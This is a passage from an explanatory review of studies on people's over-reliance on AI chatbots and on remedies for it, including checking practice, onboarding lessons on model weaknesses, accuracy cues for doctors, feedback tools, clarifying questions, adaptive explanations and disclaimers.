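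Practice has limits too. In the translation game that Han and colleagues studied, players with only basic French did not get better at choosing which sentences to send for correction. A course on checking may likewise do little for people in a subject they don't know, unless it teaches them where to look things up. Practice could also make people too suspicious if the exercises contain far more errors than the model normally makes. For example, staff who train on exercises where half the chatbot's answers are wrong may later distrust a model that is nearly always right.

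To settle the question, researchers would need to compare practice and explanation in the same trial. They could randomly assign people to one of four lessons of equal length. The first would explain how models work, the second would have people practise checking real answers and tell them immediately whether each answer was correct, the third would split the time equally between the two, and the fourth would cover an unrelated topic. A few days later, and again after three months, everyone would use a current model on questions with known answers, some in the subject they had practised and some in a new one. They should be free to look things up, as they would at work.

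The trial would have to record how many wrong answers people accepted, how many right ones they rejected, their final scores and how long they took. It would also have to be much larger than most trials so far. Over-reliance among the Estonian students had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. With that much variation, the trial would need about 130 people in each group, or more than 500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

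If explanation helps, people who learned how models work should reject more wrong answers than people who had the unrelated lesson, without rejecting more right ones. If practice helps more, people who practised should do better still, including in the new subject. If practice only makes people suspicious, they will reject more answers, both right and wrong, and their scores may fall.

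## Can onboarding and interface design do what training does not?

By the time someone who has taken a course on AI has to decide whether to believe a particular answer, they may have forgotten the course or be using a newer model with different weaknesses. Many designers therefore want to help people when they make that decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts the remedies for over-reliance into two main kinds: those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves, and those that help them understand how reliable the system is.

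The usual objection is that people who rely on a cue may never learn to judge answers without it. If they check only when a warning light turns red, they have no protection when the light is wrong or missing.

An aid can also make people more cautious without improving their judgement. A simple test is to subtract the share of wrong answers they accept from the share of right answers they accept. If a warning lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 30% and of right answers from 90% to 80%, the gap is still 50 points.

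### Teaching people where a model fails

Onboarding is guidance at or near first use that shows people what a system does well and badly. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, prepared such lessons automatically. They recorded how people did a task alone, and when people chose to use the AI's answers. An algorithm then placed similar examples close together and searched for regions where people should have relied on the AI more, or less, than they did.

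A language model described each region in words. In one example, it first described a region as a highway at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather. The algorithm then looked for photos that exposed faults in the description, such as one of a busy city street at night, which lay outside the region. After two rounds, the model had added that the highway was uncongested, which distinguished the region from other night scenes.

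For each region, users tried an example, saw the AI's answer and learned whether their own answer and the AI's were right. They then read the region's description, the advice to use or ignore the AI, and how accurate people and the AI were on such cases. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks: finding traffic lights in blurred photos with an image-recognition program, and answering exam questions with GPT-3.5. They also tried showing the advice beside each AI answer.

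| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With the AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With the AI and advice beside each answer | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With the AI, onboarding and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Onboarding significantly improved people's accuracy on the traffic-light task. People and the program were about equally accurate, so simply relying on it more often would have made little difference. People probably got better at choosing when to rely on it, or at spotting traffic lights themselves. Another group practised with feedback but without the descriptions and scored 80.4%, which is not clearly different from the score with or without full onboarding.

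With GPT-3.5, onboarding had no detectable effect. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this is because the model was much better than the participants, which left less to gain, and because its explanations often expressed uncertainty already. Showing advice beside each answer added 6 seconds per question and seemed to lower scores by about 5 points, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple tests).

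Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated the failure with GPT-3.5 in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They argue that a weakness is worth teaching if it accounts for a good share of the model's errors and the model fails often enough when it comes up:

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

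Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a maths test, 30 of them on fractions, and gets 40 fraction questions right. Fractions then have a coverage of 30%, which is their share of all errors, and an error ratio of 0.75, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, or one wrong answer in three.

On 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five kinds of problem above that threshold, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. As models improve, there may be fewer simple rules to teach, although doctors might want to know about much rarer failures.

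Poor descriptions may also explain the earlier result. When Stringham and colleagues tested Mozannar and colleagues' method on known weaknesses, its descriptions scored at most 3.25 out of 5 for accuracy. Giving GPT-4o a list of the errors and asking it what they had in common often did better, with scores close to 4.

Stringham and colleagues then taught 20 people the original descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses. Before and after the lesson, participants said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. Eighteen predicted its failures better afterwards. The average improvement was large (d = 0.88) but varied greatly by subject. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions they did not fit.

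This suggests that onboarding can teach people to anticipate a language model's errors, which is different from making them generally wary. However, the study had no control group and used the same questions before and after the lesson. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had tried recruiting online, but in their last pilot only two of six people seemed to understand the task.

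Lessons like these also go out of date when the company changes the model. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend telling users about such changes, so they know when to adjust their expectations.

### A traffic light for doctors

In the trial of doctors in Pakistan, planted errors lowered diagnostic scores despite 20 hours of AI training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tested whether an on-screen cue would help (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

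A randomly chosen group of doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks. Beside the advice on each case, they saw a numerical accuracy rating and a red, orange or green light, based on the average rating from three language models. Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be large or quite small.

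The overall score does not show whether the doctors got better at telling good advice from bad. Because half the advice was flawed, doctors could have scored higher just by becoming more suspicious of all of it. In a clinic where ChatGPT is usually right, the same suspicion could lower their scores. The doctors also saw the benchmark figure and the light together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

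The trial's registered plan, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces under the same title, was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each to rate their confidence in the advice. The light would be red if their average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at or above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. One of the three raters was therefore the model that had given the advice.

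Strict rules for a green light make false reassurance less likely but do not rule it out, since all three models could make the same mistake with high confidence. Errors may also have been easier to detect in the trial than they would be in practice, because the researchers inserted them deliberately and GPT-5.1 may detect inserted errors more readily than its own.

Suppose ChatGPT gives wrong advice in ten of 100 cases, and a doctor without the light would notice five of the errors. With the light, the doctor looks closely only at red cases and catches every error among them. If the light turns red for eight of the ten errors, the doctor misses two instead of five, but if it turns red for only four, the doctor misses six. A doctor who trusts the light this much will miss more errors with it than without it if it flags fewer errors than the doctor would have caught alone.

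Too many warnings can also do harm. In Han and colleagues' translation game, players acted on so many highlights that their scores fell.

The plan describes a single session of about 75 minutes, with the light available throughout for the doctors assigned to it. It includes no later test without the light, so the trial was not designed to show whether they learned anything lasting.

### Tools for giving feedback

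FeedbackGPT, which Sharma and colleagues presented at the CHI conference in 2026, helps people tell a chatbot what is wrong with its answers. It looks like ChatGPT, with extra tools aimed at the four barriers to feedback that the researchers had found in their interviews. They count six tools but describe seven:

| Tool | What it does | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and highlights | Attach feedback to a particular passage | Common ground |
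| Undo and redo | Return to an earlier point in the conversation | Common ground |
| Feedback huddle | Asks questions that help the user explain a vague complaint | Communication, informativeness |
| Quick actions | Insert reusable instructions with one click | Informativeness |
| Feedback evaluation | Suggests improvements to a message before the user sends it | Communication, informativeness |
| Explanation | Asks the model how it interpreted the feedback | Verifiability |
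| Split view | Shows two versions of an answer side by side | Verifiability |

Twenty people each completed one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, in random order, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The tasks, such as a fellowship application, drew on their own experience, so the model needed information only they had. FeedbackGPT mainly used GPT-4o, without changes to the model itself.

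| Users' feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Messages that said what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Messages that were clearly worded | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All the differences except the one in clarity were statistically significant. People still wrote messages like "Need one more version". They may not have written all of the extra text themselves, since quick actions inserted ready-made text and the system added highlighted passages to their messages.

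Better feedback did not noticeably improve the results. Participants rated the finished text 3.91 out of 5 with FeedbackGPT and 3.87 with ChatGPT, and they rated their own productivity almost identically. They said FeedbackGPT improved their ability to guide the AI. They may only have felt more in control, but the study could easily have missed a real improvement because it used two short writing tasks rated by the writers themselves. The tools also took effort to use, and nine of the 20 participants still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback fell on them.

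The experiment did not test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, or whether they gave better feedback after returning to an ordinary chatbot. The explanation tool could even mislead them, because an explanation written after an answer can be convincing but false. Sharma and colleagues argue, though, that such explanations stay close to what the model produced.

### When the chatbot asks the questions

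Many assistants now ask about a user's preferences before they answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before each answer. One of the three answers met all the requirements in the brief, and the other two each broke one requirement.

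For example, the brief for buying a smart lock required installation within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Gap | 22 points | 24 points |
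| Average time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions made people accept more answers, both correct and faulty, without making them noticeably better at telling the two apart. Accepting more of the correct answers was partly a real benefit, because these answers suited people better and needed fewer changes.

They were especially likely to miss a fault in something the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with such a fault, compared with 43% when the fault lay elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people regarded a topic as settled once they had discussed it, or were reassured to see their own preference in the answer. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

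Answering such questions configures the assistant in a small way, so this result is some of the most direct evidence for the sceptics' view. People felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. In the earlier experiment with Gemini, a greater sense of control strengthened people's intentions to check facts, but Zheng and colleagues recorded what people did. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey of trust alone could have missed the problem.

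All the planted faults were broken requirements, so the results may not apply to factual errors. Participants used the same version of the assistant for all three tasks, and nobody tested whether those who had answered questions read more carefully once the questions stopped.

### Adapting the interface to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed what people saw according to how much they trusted the AI at that moment. Members of the public answered 30 science questions, and doctors chose diagnoses for 30 cases. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

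In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated the "AI" and controlled its accuracy. Without any intervention, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When trust fell below 5, the system added reasons why its answer might be right. This reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust rose above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing such explanations every time worked less well and sometimes made decisions worse. Making trusting users wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance, but showing distrustful users a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

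The researchers repeated the test on science questions with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group. When people's trust was very high or very low and their first answer differed from the model's, their final accuracy was 67.8% with the adaptive explanations and 58.4% without. They accepted the model's right answers more often than its wrong ones by about 32 percentage points with the explanations, compared with 17 without. People had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more or less cautious.

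The explanations may have helped partly by revealing when the model's answers were inconsistent. The model answered each question ten times. Any argument against its main answer came from an attempt that had reached the other answer, so seeing such an argument was a clue that the answers had varied.

This would be harder in an ordinary chatbot, because people do not normally rate their trust after every answer or learn straight away whether the answer was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's earlier interactions with the AI, but the best estimates correlated only moderately (0.51) with the trust people reported. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five behaviour patterns associated with over-reliance, which might eventually help a chatbot detect over-reliance as it happens.

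A company that can estimate users' trust could also use the estimates to sell things or win back doubtful customers. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling people when an assistant is modelling their trust. One way to do that would be a display like TalkTuner's dashboard, which showed what a chatbot had inferred about its user.

### Disclaimers

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is much easier to add than any of these aids. But if the same notice appears below every answer, it can at best remind people to check, and can't help them identify which answers to doubt.

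The evidence on such notices is mostly indirect. Hannig and colleagues' comparison of a German university's chatbot with ChatGPT can't isolate the effect of a warning, because the two products differed in much more than where their warnings appeared.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) gave people messages about what language models are and tested how these affected their reliance on the models. The messages changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models, but the paper calls the effects on reliance "nuanced". It also cites several studies in which people relied less on a model that expressed uncertainty.

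Telling users how uncertain the model is about a particular answer is more useful than a general notice if the stated uncertainty matches the model's real confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues' simulation suggested. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people take plain statements from a chatbot as confident ones, so the tone of every answer works against a small notice at the bottom of the screen. None of this work shows that a fixed disclaimer helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, or that its effect lasts after it disappears.

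### What people keep when the help stops

Of these aids, only onboarding was tested after it had ended, and even then people took the test in the same session as the lessons. In the other experiments, researchers measured the effect of an aid while people were still using it.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) gives some reason to expect little lasting benefit. Talking to an AI made people believe less misinformation, but did not give them lasting skill in recognising it when they later judged new examples alone. But the AI argued about particular claims, whereas a traffic light shows only how much to trust an answer, so people might learn more or less from it.

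Dependence on an aid matters little if the aid is accurate and always there, and few people worry about how well they would spell without a spellchecker. Chatbot users can't count on an aid always being there, because they switch between products and companies change the interfaces without asking them. An aid may teach more if people have to judge the answer before they see the aid's cue, and then find out whether they were right. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants did almost exactly this 30 times, but always with the AI's help available, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without it.
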